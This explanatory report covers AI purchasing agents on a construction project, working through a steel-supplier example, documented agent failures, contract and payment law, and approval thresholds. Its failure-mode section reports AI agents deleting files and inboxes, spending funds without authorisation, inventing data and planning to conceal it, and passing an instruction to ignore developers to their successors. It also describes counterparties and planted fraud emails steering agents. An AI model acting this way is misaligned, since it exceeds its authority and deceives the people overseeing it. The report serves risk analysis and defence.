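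The €288,000 covers only the cancellation fee and the deposit. If the switch stands, the contractor still has to pay B the €972,000 left on its price after the deposit. In total, the steel then costs €360,000 more than under the original plan. If the project manager tries to reverse the switch, the loss depends on whether A will reinstate the order and whether B will return the deposit.

All the routine checks passed. Supplier B was on the approved list, the price matched the quote, the deposit was the agreed 10%, and the money went to the right account. None of these checks compared switching suppliers with moving the crane.

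### Two separate errors

The agent misread the forecast and also followed a bad instruction. Correcting them one at a time separates their effects. The costs below are averages at the true 40% chance of closure and assume that crews do other work first if the steel is late.

| | Told to minimise total cost | Told to avoid delay above all |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 40% correctly | Keeps the crane booking: €46,800 | Switches to supplier B: €360,000 |
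| Misreads it as 90% | Moves the crane: €67,000 | Switches to supplier B: €360,000 |

With a sensible goal, the misreading would have cost €20,200 on average, because the agent would have moved a crane it should have left alone. The instruction to avoid delay costs €313,200, even if the agent reads the forecast perfectly. Under that instruction, the agent would have made the same switch at a 5% chance of closure.

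Correct data alone would not have saved the project. The switch would have been unjustified even if a storm had been certain, because moving the crane would still have cost only €67,000.

Investigators the next morning will probably find the 90% figure first, because it is plainly wrong and easy to fix. If they stop there, the agent will switch suppliers again at the next storm warning, even with accurate figures. They should rerun the night's decisions with the correct forecast to see whether the agent still cancels supplier A's order, which would mean that something besides the forecast is wrong.

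### Failure modes and the evidence for them

A bad goal is one of several ways a wrong change can reach a supplier or a bank. Most documented cases come from software work, personal assistants and simulations, and none described here comes from a construction project. Few companies let an agent commit money without review, and those that do have little reason to publish the agent's mistakes, so the shortage of cases is weak evidence that such failures are rare.

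| Failure mode | Documented in project or supply work? |
|---|---|
| A goal that omits a cost | Only in simulated supply chains |
| Authority exceeded | No. Inferred from personal assistants and software work |
| A payment milestone met on paper only | No. Inferred from models that invented missing data |
| One change setting off others | Only in simulated supply chains |
| Several firms' agents buying the same scarce supply | No. Inferred from how people behave in shortages |
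| A counterparty steering the agent | Yes, on a small scale, in a real shop |
| A planted message steering the agent | No. Inferred from known weaknesses of language models and from payment fraud |

#### A goal that omits a cost

The agent treats any cost that its goal leaves out as zero, and "Avoid delay above all" leaves out the cost of avoiding delay. At a 40% chance of closure, switching to supplier B avoids 1.2 late days on average (40% of three). After subtracting what the switch saves on the idle crane and the early crews, the contractor pays about €276,000 to avoid each late day, for which the client would have charged €15,000.

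A sign of this error is an explanation that gives the days saved but not their cost. The error would be hard to miss if the agent reported the cost of each day gained next to the client's daily charge.

In the Beer Game experiments described earlier, agents with cautious instructions ordered more erratically, which showed how sensitive agents are to the wording of a goal. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which accompanied six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour in September 2026, describes a different kind of problem. One model had solved a problem correctly with code, but the task also called for a web source. Martin's (2026) *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* reports that the model uploaded its own file to the internet without permission so that it could cite it.

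The Romanian news agency Mediafax describes a similar case in *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. A model put a photo from its task online so that it could use an outside image search. In both cases, the upload succeeded but the step it was meant to enable failed, so the user lost privacy without any benefit. These incidents came largely from development and testing, and OpenAI warns against using them to estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

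#### Authority exceeded

An agent can exceed its authority because it has lost track of the limit. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to ask Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, for confirmation before acting on her email. It worked for weeks in a test inbox, but in her real inbox it lost the instruction and deleted everything. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

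A language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so software for long-running agents often replaces older text with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the agent carries on without it. A building project lasts long enough for this to matter. The contractor might tell the agent in March to ask before cancelling any order, and by June a summary could have dropped that instruction. Yue's test inbox didn't expose the problem, and a short trial with a small set of emails probably wouldn't either.

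The agent may also act on the wrong thing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, its report on the model's capabilities and risks, describes a case in which a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers) numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them, so without asking it stopped running programs and removed working files on numbers 5, 6 and 7 instead. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. A purchasing agent could similarly cancel order 4417 because it can't find order 4471.

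Developers outside OpenAI have reported that GPT-5.6 deleted their files and databases, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). That entry is an AI-written summary of press coverage, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own account.

In other cases, the agent goes ahead even though it knows or suspects that it lacks permission. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a research model had completed a coding task by using funds from someone else's test-network wallet without authorisation, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026).

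METR, which evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone about it. The catalogue doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the runs that went well. According to CryptoPotato, AvePoint, which sells software for controlling company data, attributes at least 34% of security breaches linked to AI agents to unauthorised actions. That figure also doesn't show how often agents cause breaches.

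The simplest sign is an action with no approval, or with an approval for a different order number. Software can search for both. The agent's explanations are also worth reading. If the agent argues at length that an action was harmless but doesn't name anyone who permitted it, it may have substituted its own judgment for permission.

#### A payment milestone met on paper only

Construction contracts often pay in stages, as the work reaches agreed milestones. Suppose supplier A's contract pays 30% of the price, €270,000, once the steel is on board the ship. Supplier A prepares the shipping papers on Thursday for loading on Friday. High winds stop the loading, but the papers have already gone out. The agent reads them, marks the milestone as complete and starts the payment while the steel is still on the quay.

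The contractor has then paid for a shipment that hasn't happened, and it has lost some of its influence over Supplier A. The supplier had a strong reason to get the steel onto the next ship while €270,000 depended on it. The plan is also wrong, because every task that waits for the steel is now scheduled from a false date.

This can happen even when suppliers are careful and honest. If a payment form needs a loading date and no document contains one, a language model may fill in a plausible date, and the agent would then have created the evidence used to release the payment.

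OpenAI's September reports describe similar cases. One model couldn't retrieve revenue figures, even after using an access key it had found online. It invented the figures and claimed they came from the website the user had asked for. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this ten days later. Many payments would clear in that time.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes planned such concealment in the notes it wrote to itself during long tasks. In one example, an agent that couldn't find historical data proposed to invent plausible values and tell the user only if asked. In another, the agent noticed that its sources didn't match their labels and left a note not to mention it. OpenAI found this behaviour in 2.15% of the notes it monitored during the model's training, and in 0.27% for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

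The newer rate is much lower, but an agent on a long project may write many such notes. At ten a week, it would write 520 in a year, and at a rate of 0.27%, one or two of those would contain a plan to hide something. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the rate in training carries over to ordinary use.

A milestone is suspect if its only evidence comes from the agent or from the party being paid. It is also suspect if it is marked as met but the events that should follow don't happen. If the steel is on board, for example, the ship should leave port within a day or so, and the carrier's tracking should show it.

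#### One change setting off others

Other software treats a change in the plan as fact. After the switch to supplier B, the steel will come by road, so a transport agent cancels the lorries booked at the port. An insurance agent ends the cover for the sea voyage, and a finance agent draws on the company's credit to pay the deposit. Each agent responds correctly to a change that was wrong. When the project manager restores supplier A in the morning, that doesn't automatically rebook the lorries or reinstate the insurance.

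Errors also build up within a single agent's work. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer whom Goldman quotes, warns that an agent that gets 95% of steps right becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real workflows can do better if a check partway through catches an early mistake, or worse if one misread forecast makes every later step wrong.

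An agent can produce evidence that seems to confirm its own mistake. After receiving the cancellation, supplier A takes the steel off the ship's cargo list. The agent checks the tracking data the next day, finds that the steel isn't moving and concludes that A was going to be late. To prevent this, the software should mark any data that the agent's own actions could have changed.

The best experimental evidence is agent bullwhip in the Beer Game. OpenAI's reports describe an unreleased model that put instructions unrelated to its task into 27 of its working notes, including one to ignore the developer's messages. Later stages of the work start from those notes, so the instructions were passed on to the agent's successors. CryptoPotato quotes AvePoint's chief executive warning that a malfunctioning agent could pass wrong information to others and trigger a chain of unauthorised actions, but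 he gives no example from a real supply chain.

People can spot a cascade by its burst of changes within a few minutes of one another, often in parts of the project that have little to do with the original event. If the software labels each later action with the event that started the cascade, the project manager can list everything that followed from the misread forecast. Without that record, somebody has to reconstruct the list from several companies' emails.

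#### Several firms' agents buying the same scarce supply

A storm can threaten several contractors' steel supply at once. If their agents read the same forecast and run on similar language models, they may all turn to supplier B within minutes of each other. Each agent compares its options using B's current price and capacity, as though it were the only buyer. B may be full by the time the orders arrive, and a contractor whose agent cancelled its order with supplier A before securing one with B would have no steel.

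Agents could also make the shortage look worse than it is. Suppose five contractors each need 100 tonnes and supplier B can make only 300. B divides the steel in proportion to the orders, so each contractor gets 60 tonnes. An agent that expects to receive 60% of its order can ask for 167 tonnes to try to get 100. If all five do this, the orders rise to about 835 tonnes and each contractor still gets 60. Supplier B sees far more demand than exists. It may raise its prices or buy extra raw steel, and the agents will cancel the surplus orders once they have what they need.

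People already behave this way in shortages, and supply chain researchers call it shortage gaming. It is uncertain whether AI agents would do it more. They can place and cancel orders faster than people can, and agents built on the same model may react the same way when human buyers would react differently. The Beer Game can't be used to answer this question, because its companies have no competitors. In the first half of 2027, JP Morgan and Hyundai Card plan to study how several agents negotiate and settle payments with each other, but their work doesn't concern scarce goods.

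A contractor can detect its own part in the problem by comparing each order with the quantity the plan needs. The other firms' orders are harder to see, but quotes that expire within minutes, or a price that rises each time the agent requests a quote, suggest that other buyers are active.

#### A counterparty or planted message steering the agent

The clearest case of an agent agreeing to spend money without its owner's authorisation began in January 2026. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a very small startup in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Before going to bed, he asked an AI agent called Tasklet to arrange it. The agent searched for people connected with the event, messaged them and had a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland.

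By morning the agent had secured Heyneman a place by agreeing to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship, which went against his instructions and which he couldn't afford. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. This account comes from The Star's *AI agents*, a reprint of a March 2026 New York Times article.

The article doesn't include the messages, so it isn't clear whether the businessman talked the agent into the sponsorship or the agent lost track of its instructions. A long negotiation makes both more likely. The other side wants to make a sale, and each concession brings the agent closer to completing its task, while the spending limit gets further back in the conversation. The deal didn't require a trick, and the businessman may not have known that the agent lacked authority.

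The Davos agent caused trouble by making a promise in a conversation, which a company's purchasing software would never have detected. It did this without a purchase order or access to a bank account. At the cold store, an agent that can email supplier B could write "we'll take it at that price" and skip the first three steps of the path to payment. Controlling orders and payments does not prevent this if the contractor lets the agent write freely to suppliers.

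The closest case in supply work is a small shop in Anthropic's office, where staff persuaded an agent to sell tungsten cubes at a loss. The agent set prices for real stock, though the sums were small and some customers were testing it for fun. A supplier would have more to gain and could try the same arguments on many customers' agents.

A run of concessions that all favour the other side is the warning sign. The software can list the price, deposit and cancellation terms after each message so that gradual changes stand out. It can also repeat the agent's limits in every prompt, which keeps them prominent in a long exchange but doesn't guarantee that the agent obeys them.

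A planted message can do more damage, because the sender doesn't need to make a deal. Suppose a fraudster learns that the contractor is buying steel from supplier B and emails the agent in B's name to report a new bank account. If the agent updates B's record, the next payment goes to the fraudster. The invoice still matches the order, because the goods and the amount are correct. Criminals have long used this trick on accounts staff. If one agent handles the emails, supplier records and payments, the fraud could succeed without any employee seeing it.

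A change of bank details shortly before a large payment is the warning sign here, especially if the sender asks for speed or gives a new phone number. The contractor should hold the payment and call supplier B on the number it used before the email arrived.

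## Establishing who is bound and who bears the loss

After an agent makes a mistake, the contractor needs to know whether it is bound by what the agent agreed and who bears the loss of any money already paid out. Suppose a fraudster's email leads the agent to change supplier B's bank details, and the €108,000 deposit goes to the fraudster. The order with B is still valid, so the contractor still owes B a deposit. If the bank followed the agreed procedure for the first payment, the contractor probably can't recover that money from the bank and so pays twice.

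Both answers depend on the country. The cold store could be anywhere, so it can serve to test several countries' rules.

### Contracts made by software in the United States

Contract law in the US is mostly state law. Every state except New York, plus the District of Columbia, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, that state's version of the Act's central rule, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or read the terms. According to the Act's official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The contractor therefore can't escape its order with supplier B by showing that everyone was asleep. New York has its own statute, and the federal E-SIGN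 Act has a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce.

UETA also treats the agent's actions as those of the person using it. In an example from the comments, a computer sends a purchase order when stock data meets certain conditions, and the order counts as the owner's. A private instruction to the agent, such as a spending limit, is unlikely to help the user if the supplier had no way of knowing about it. The businessman who agreed the Davos sponsorship with an AI agent may also have had no way of knowing about such an instruction.

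Under Section 10 of UETA, the outcome of an error in a message between the parties depends on who made the error and what checks the parties had agreed to use.

If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Suppose the contractor's agent orders 20,000 bolts instead of 2,000. If the contractor and the supplier had agreed that the supplier's software would send back any unusually large order for confirmation, but the supplier had switched this check off, the contractor could avoid the order.

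A person who makes a mistake while dealing with another firm's software has a separate right to cancel if the software gave them no chance to correct it. They must report the mistake promptly and return whatever they received, without having benefited from it. This right covers only human errors, so a contractor can't use it when its own agent orders the wrong quantity. A person who mistypes an order to the contractor's agent can use it, so a company that lets an agent take orders should add a confirmation step.

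The ordinary law of mistake covers everything else. In most states, a party can escape a contract because of its own mistake if the mistake concerns a basic assumption and matters a great deal, the party did not accept the risk, and either the other side had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A contractor that authorized an agent to place orders overnight may well have accepted that risk.

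### The UN model law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the accompanying guide that the law covers both software that follows fixed rules and software whose output is unpredictable. The law applies to making, changing and ending contracts, so it would cover the cancellation notice to supplier A.

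The parties can agree on how to decide who an automated message is attributed to. If they haven't, it is attributed to the person who uses the system to send such messages, even if the result was unexpected. A company can't excuse a breach of contract just because its software caused it.

Article 8, which countries can leave out, limits this. The other party can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. An order for 20,000 bolts might qualify if the contractor had bought 2,000 for every similar building. The switch to supplier B almost certainly wouldn't, because B received an order at the price it had quoted and had no reason to suspect a mistake. A contractor that tells an agent to "avoid delay above all" could also reasonably expect it to pay more for faster delivery.

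### Quoine v B2C2

The best-known judgment on a mistaken contract between two programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a platform for trading cryptocurrencies and also placed most of the standing offers on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that made those offers. The program stopped receiving outside prices and placed no new offers, so few offers were left by 19 April.

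Two customers had borrowed ether, one of the currencies. With so few offers available, the platform's software calculated that they might be unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best prices on offer, which came from another trader, B2C2. When B2C2's software lacked market data, it used a fallback price of ten bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin.

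Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The platform's terms described filled orders as irreversible. Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant" price, but the court held that the statement was not part of the contract because Quoine hadn't given users enough notice of it.

Quoine's other main defence was mistake. Under Singapore's common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. The courts can also set a contract aside in equity, a more flexible body of rules, if the other party should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably.

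But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the software until the contracts were formed. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The defence failed because he had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions. The majority also thought the customers were mistaken about how the platform would behave, not about the terms of the trades.

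Jonathan Mance, the one dissenting judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. B2C2's own programmer had emailed Quoine early the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Nobody had yet relied on the trades, so reversing them would have harmed no one. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade through software without keeping a right to review the result, and that a court shouldn't invent one for them.

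Mance's test seems fairer for a price that is wrong by a factor of 250, but it would rarely release a company from a contract its agent made by mistake, because most expensive agent errors look like ordinary business to the other side, as the order to supplier B did. English courts may also reject his approach, since they have doubted that equity can undo a contract because of one party's mistake.

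It is unclear how the majority's test would apply to a language model. The majority was dealing with deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. A language model may give different outputs for the same input, and no programmer chose its answer in advance. Suppose a supplier's AI sales agent writes in its log that 20,000 bolts is ten times the usual order, then accepts the order anyway. A court would have to decide whether the supplier knew. UNCITRAL considered writing a rule on state of mind but left the matter to judges.

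| Rule | 20,000 bolts ordered instead of 2,000 | Switch to supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| UETA section 10 (US states that adopted it) | Avoidable if the supplier skipped an agreed check; otherwise the law of mistake applies | Probably binding |
| UNCITRAL's article 8 (only where enacted) | The supplier can't rely on it if it should have seen the error | Probably binding |
| *Quoine*, majority (Singapore) | Probably binding unless the supplier knew, or should have known and exploited the mistake | Probably binding |
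| *Quoine*, dissent (not the law) | Probably reversible until someone relies on it | Probably binding |

### Mistaken payments

For business payments in the US, the main rules are in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code and a second approver. According to a law firm's alert on Mondaq, an unauthorised payment order generally still binds the customer if the bank follows the procedure in good faith.

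At the cold store, the bank sent the right amount to supplier B's real account after the agreed checks. The only mistake was the decision behind the payment, so the contractor would have to ask B for its money back.

Article 4A has an exception for orders sent by an outsider who didn't get access through the customer. An agent using the contractor's own login would hardly qualify. Another rule covers some errors in the order, such as a duplicate or an inflated amount. The bank can bear the loss if the parties agreed on a procedure to detect such errors, the customer followed it and the bank didn't, and the procedure would have caught the error. The bank must also, within limits, follow the customer's written instructions restricting payments. A contractor could instruct its bank to refuse any payment to an account less than five days old in its records. If the bank paid the fraudster anyway,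 the contractor would have a much better claim.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the form agreed with its bank. Business customers can agree to give up some of the protections that consumers have. The contractor should check its bank agreement before connecting an agent to the account.

#### Consumers and cards

US consumers have more protection, although less than they might expect. Under the federal Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, a transfer generally counts as authorised if the customer gave the agent their login, even if the customer didn't want that transfer. This applies until the customer tells the bank that the agent's permission has ended. Regulation Z covers credit cards and lets customers dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. According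 to Mondaq's alert, the merchant then bears the loss in practice.

The card networks added their own requirements in 2026. According to Mondaq's alert, Visa requires companies offering agent payments to register with it, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance. Following the networks' rules probably protects a company from their fines, but a customer can still sue it for exceeding the customer's instructions.

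Blaze Media (2026) reports that Wells Fargo and Citi use their terms to hold customers responsible for mistakes by any agent the customers allow to use their accounts. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI, but the article relies mainly on the head of a company that sells identity checks. A promise to consumers may not cover a business's card.

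These terms came as banks were finding agents inside customers' accounts, often using logins the customers had supplied. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*, which summarises an Axios report, notes that the reports didn't establish any financial losses. So the terms show how banks want to divide future losses, but are little evidence of how often agents cause them.

### The user and the provider of the agent

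If neither the supplier nor the bank has to return the money, the contractor may try to recover it from the company that provided the agent. The law is least settled on these claims. Mondaq's alert concludes that US statutes leave them to general common-law principles, so the result depends on what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist. UNCITRAL's model law also leaves claims against providers to other law.

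The contractor's case is strongest if the software failed to do something the provider had promised. For example, an order for €1,080,000 might go through despite a €50,000 limit. A bad decision within the limits is harder to blame on the provider. In the alert's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated preference, but the connection leaves only an hour to clear customs, collect the bags and check them in again. The traveller can argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, while the provider can argue that nobody asked for a longer connection.

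An instruction to "avoid delay above all" would weaken the contractor's position further, because the agent would have done what the contractor asked. The provider's contract may also limit what the contractor can recover, since software suppliers often cap their liability at a year's fees. If the contractor pays €2,000 a month, that cap would be €24,000, while the switch to B costs it €360,000. Before signing, the contractor should ask for a higher cap on claims for payments that break a limit the provider agreed to enforce, and for access to the logs it would need to prove that a payment broke the limit.

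### Changing the plan under a long contract

The contractor also has a contract with the client. It can last for years and usually sets out who may change the work and how. Common standard forms include NEC4, published in the UK, and those published by FIDIC, an international federation of consulting engineers. These forms are contracts, not laws, so parties often amend them, and their effect depends on the law the parties have chosen.

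#### Who may order a variation

A variation is a change to the work the contractor has promised to do. Under NEC4's main construction contract, the client's Project Manager orders one by instructing a change to the Scope, the document that describes the work. Under FIDIC's 2017 Red Book, the client's appointed Engineer orders variations.

The contractor can usually choose where to buy its steel. But if supplier B offers a different grade, the steel may not meet the client's specification, and the contractor could have to replace it at its own expense. The planning agent should therefore ask for the client's approval before ordering a cheaper or faster substitute.

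An agent working for the client can cause the opposite problem. If it emails "please raise the roof by a metre", the contractor may do the work and then find that nobody with authority ordered it. The Red Book requires the Engineer's assistants to be natural persons, so software can't fill that role. NEC4 lets the Project Manager delegate tasks after notifying the contractor, but it was written for people, and it is unclear whether software could receive that authority. The contractor should ask the named person to confirm the instruction before starting.

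#### Notice deadlines

Long contracts often require a party to give notice if it wants to claim extra time or money. Under NEC4, the contractor generally has eight weeks to do so after becoming aware of the event. If it misses that deadline, it can lose the right to more time and money, unless the event came from certain actions by the client's own team. The Red Book allows 28 days from when the claiming party became aware of the event or should have. It sets a further deadline for the detailed claim and gives a late claimant some chance to justify the delay. English courts generally enforce clear deadlines like these, but some other countries' laws are less strict.

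Suppose the port closes on 1 June and the cold store contract gives the contractor extra time for port closures. The deadline for giving notice is 29 June under the Red Book's rule and 27 July under NEC4's. With enough extra time, the contractor would owe nothing for late days and wouldn't need to pay crews to come early. The storm would then cost it €60,000 for the idle crane instead of €117,000, so missing the notice deadline would cost it €57,000.

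An agent can help by tracking these dates, but it creates a precise record of when the information arrived. If its log shows the closure at 22:00 on 1 June, the client can argue that the contractor knew then, even if the project manager read the log a week later. The law hasn't settled whether an agent's knowledge is treated as its user's, so the contractor should count from the time in the log. UETA also treats an email as received when it reaches the system a company uses for that kind of message, even if no person has seen it.

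The agent has to send the right kind of notice, too. Under NEC4, an early warning raises a possible problem but doesn't claim extra time. An agent that sends an early warning about the storm and marks the task as complete could miss the deadline for claiming that time. NEC4 also requires each formal notification to be separate from other messages, so a claim inside a weekly progress report may not count.

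#### Force majeure and changes in the law

A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from doing what it promised. English law has no general rule of this kind, so whether a party is excused depends on the wording of the clause. French law has such a rule in article 1218 of the Civil Code, which applies even if the contract doesn't mention it.

A storm at the port may not qualify as force majeure. The Red Book excludes events that the affected party could reasonably have avoided or overcome, and the client can point out that supplier B would have delivered on time. Higher cost alone is rarely an excuse. The contractor might also look to the clauses on bad weather, but in both forms these generally concern weather at the building site, which could be hundreds of kilometres from the port. The Red Book allows 14 days to give notice of force majeure and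 28 days for an ordinary claim, so the agent needs both deadlines.

Change-of-law clauses can move the cost of a new tariff or safety rule to the client. NEC4's clause applies only if the parties select it, and it covers changes in the law of the country where the site is, after the contract date. The Red Book's clause also concerns the country of the site but covers changes from a date shortly before the tender. A foreign government's export tax would probably fall outside both. A proposed tariff hasn't changed the law, so the agent should prepare the notice and wait to claim until the tariff takes effect.

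#### What an automatic notice may concede

Language models tend to explain themselves, and an explanation in a formal notice can damage the contractor's case.

| Sentence in the agent's notice | How the other side could use it |
|---|---|
| "We have known about this since 1 June" | As the start of the notice period |
| "Supplier B could have delivered on time" | As proof that the storm didn't prevent performance |
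| "We booked the crane too early" | As an admission that the contractor caused the extra cost |
| "The frame will be three days late" | As a reason to refuse a later claim for six days |
| "We will not be taking the steel" | As a refusal to perform the contract |

The last sentence is the riskiest, because a clear refusal can entitle supplier A to end the contract and claim damages under both English and US law. For US sales of goods, the Uniform Commercial Code generally lets a buyer withdraw its refusal until the seller cancels, materially changes its position or treats the refusal as final. Supplier A could do any of these before the project manager wakes up.

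To reduce the risk, the contractor can give the agent a template for each notice, with fields for the event, the date and the contract clause, but none for opinions about cause or fault. A sentence reserving the contractor's other rights is useful, but it won't make a cancellation count as only an inquiry.

### Clauses the parties can add

The rules leave the parties a lot of freedom, so a short clause can remove much of the doubt about an agent's messages. Such clauses are safest in the signed contract, where the other side can't easily claim it had no notice of them. Quoine couldn't rely on its cancellation term because it hadn't given users enough notice. A lawyer would need to adapt the wording below to the governing law.

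A **named authority** clause could read: "Only the people listed in Schedule 1 may place, change or cancel an order worth more than €50,000. A message from an automated system does not place, change or cancel such an order, whatever its wording." Supplier B would then know that the agent couldn't commit the contractor to €1,080,000. A requirement for "signed writing" is weaker, because under UETA an email from the agent can count as both signed and written. The contractor also has to follow the clause itself, because if it honours twenty large orders from the agent, a court may decide that it has waived the limit.

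**A confirmation period.** "An automated order or cancellation worth more than €50,000 takes effect only when a listed person confirms it by noon on the next working day. Without confirmation, it lapses." The contract with supplier A would need the same clause, because the contractor became liable for the €180,000 as soon as its cancellation arrived. Until an order is confirmed, B hasn't promised any steel and could sell it to someone else during a shortage. The contractor could pay B a small fee to hold the steel overnight, and it should set a shorter period for bookings that expire quickly.

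A contract can include a correction procedure, such as: "A party that finds an error in an automated message must report it within 24 hours. The other party then stops work on the order, returns any payment and may charge only the reasonable costs it has already incurred." The clause should name a staffed phone number and require both sides to keep their logs. In states that have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the clause can add to a person's right to correct a mistake but can't remove it.

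Suppose the contractor's only safeguard is the correction procedure in its contracts with both suppliers. The project manager reads the log at 07:30 and calls them. Supplier B has spent €5,000 cutting steel, so it returns the rest of the €108,000 deposit, and supplier A reinstates its order without charging the €180,000 fee. The mistake costs the contractor €5,000. A supplier that had already resold its steel or turned away another customer would have higher costs to claim, and many suppliers will want a better price before agreeing to the procedure.

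## Setting what the agent may do without approval

A correction procedure can reduce the cost of a wrong order only if the supplier cooperates. The contractor has more control over which orders go out. Before connecting the agent to anything that can buy or pay, the contractor should therefore decide which actions the agent may take without approval.

Whether an action should need approval depends mostly on four things: how much a mistake would cost, how much of that the contractor could get back, how long the action can wait, and whether the agent has done something like it before. Price alone is a poor guide. If a supplier will take back €5,000 of standard bolts for a 10% fee, ordering them puts only €500 at risk, but an email to supplier A that costs nothing to send can create a €180,000 debt.

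### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule combines these features. A person should review an action when

p × c × L > r + d,

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L is the loss the contractor couldn't recover, r is the cost of the review and d is the expected cost of the delay.

Without a review, the expected loss from an action is p × L, where p is the probability that the action is wrong and L is the loss if it is. A review prevents a share c of that expected loss, but it takes the reviewer's time, and the delay may cause harm, d. L depends on how much is at stake and how likely it is to be recovered, d depends on how much time is available, and p is higher in unfamiliar situations.

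Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer catches 60% of its errors and a review costs €20 in staff time. If waiting for the review costs nothing, the review is worthwhile when the loss from an error, L, is above about €1,700 (€20 ÷ 0.012). If waiting costs €100 on average, the break-even point rises to €10,000 (€120 ÷ 0.012).

Reviewers also sometimes reject good changes. The formula has no separate term for this, so the contractor should add the average cost of those rejections to d.

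A second reviewer costs another €20 and can catch only errors that the first one missed. If the second reviewer caught 60% of those, a second review would pay for itself above about €4,200. But people tend to rely on a colleague's approval, and if the second reviewer caught only 5% of the missed errors, the break-even point would be €50,000.

### The authority table for the cold store

The table uses the same 2% and 60%, so one review is worth 1.2% of the potential loss. Under its limits, the agent may act alone up to €1,500, just below the break-even point, and actions above €50,000 need approval from two people.

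| Action | Loss if it is wrong | Value of one review | Time available | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the steel's arrival date | None, if no purchase follows automatically | €0 | Any | Agent alone |
| Ask the crane company about later slots | None | €0 | Days | Agent alone |
| Order standard materials from an approved supplier | Up to €1,500 | Up to €18 | Hours | Agent alone, up to €5,000 a week |
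| Bring crews in early | €12,000 | €144 | About a day | One person |
| Move the crane | €20,200 | €242 | Until five days before the lift | One person |
| Send the client a claim for extra time | €57,000 | €684 | 28 days under the Red Book | Two people |
| Pay supplier B's deposit | €108,000 | €1,296 | Days | Two people |
| Switch from supplier A to supplier B | €313,200 | €3,758 | Days | Two people |
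| Change a supplier's bank details | Up to €972,000, the rest of B's price | €11,664 | Days | Barred |
| Accept a price or new terms in an email | Whatever the email promises | Unknown | Varies | Barred |
| Remove a safety constraint or raise its own limits | No upper bound | Unknown | Any | Barred |

The crane and switch figures are the average amounts wasted if the chance of closure is really 40%. "Barred" means the agent can report that something needs doing, but a person has to do it in a system the agent can't reach.

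For the switch to supplier B, the two people should approve the cancellation, the order and the deposit as one decision, because the deposit looks reasonable to anyone who assumes the switch was right. The software should also hold the cancellation until supplier B has accepted the order.

Anything new needs approval, even if the table would otherwise allow it. Ordinary software can hold the first few actions of any kind for approval, as well as any order more than three times the largest earlier one. If a contractor has never bought more than 2,000 bolts in one order, the software would hold an order for 20,000, even if the price was below the limit.

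### Where the formula misleads

Nobody knows p very well. After 30 clean test runs it could still be 10%, in which case a review is worth its cost only when more than about €330 is at stake. If p is 0.2%, that threshold is about €16,700. The contractor should use the highest value of p that its tests haven't ruled out, because a lower value would assume the agent is more reliable than the tests have shown.

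An average error rate also hides differences between actions. An agent told to "avoid delay above all" might order bolts correctly for months but make the wrong decision every time it considers switching suppliers. A fraudster can also raise p, for example by learning that the agent pays invoices below €1,500 without approval and submitting fake ones for €1,490.

Errors can also occur together. Suppose waiting for a review costs €100 per payment, so payments below the €10,000 break-even point go out without one. If the agent misreads one email and makes forty payments of €5,000 in a night, it sends €200,000 without review.

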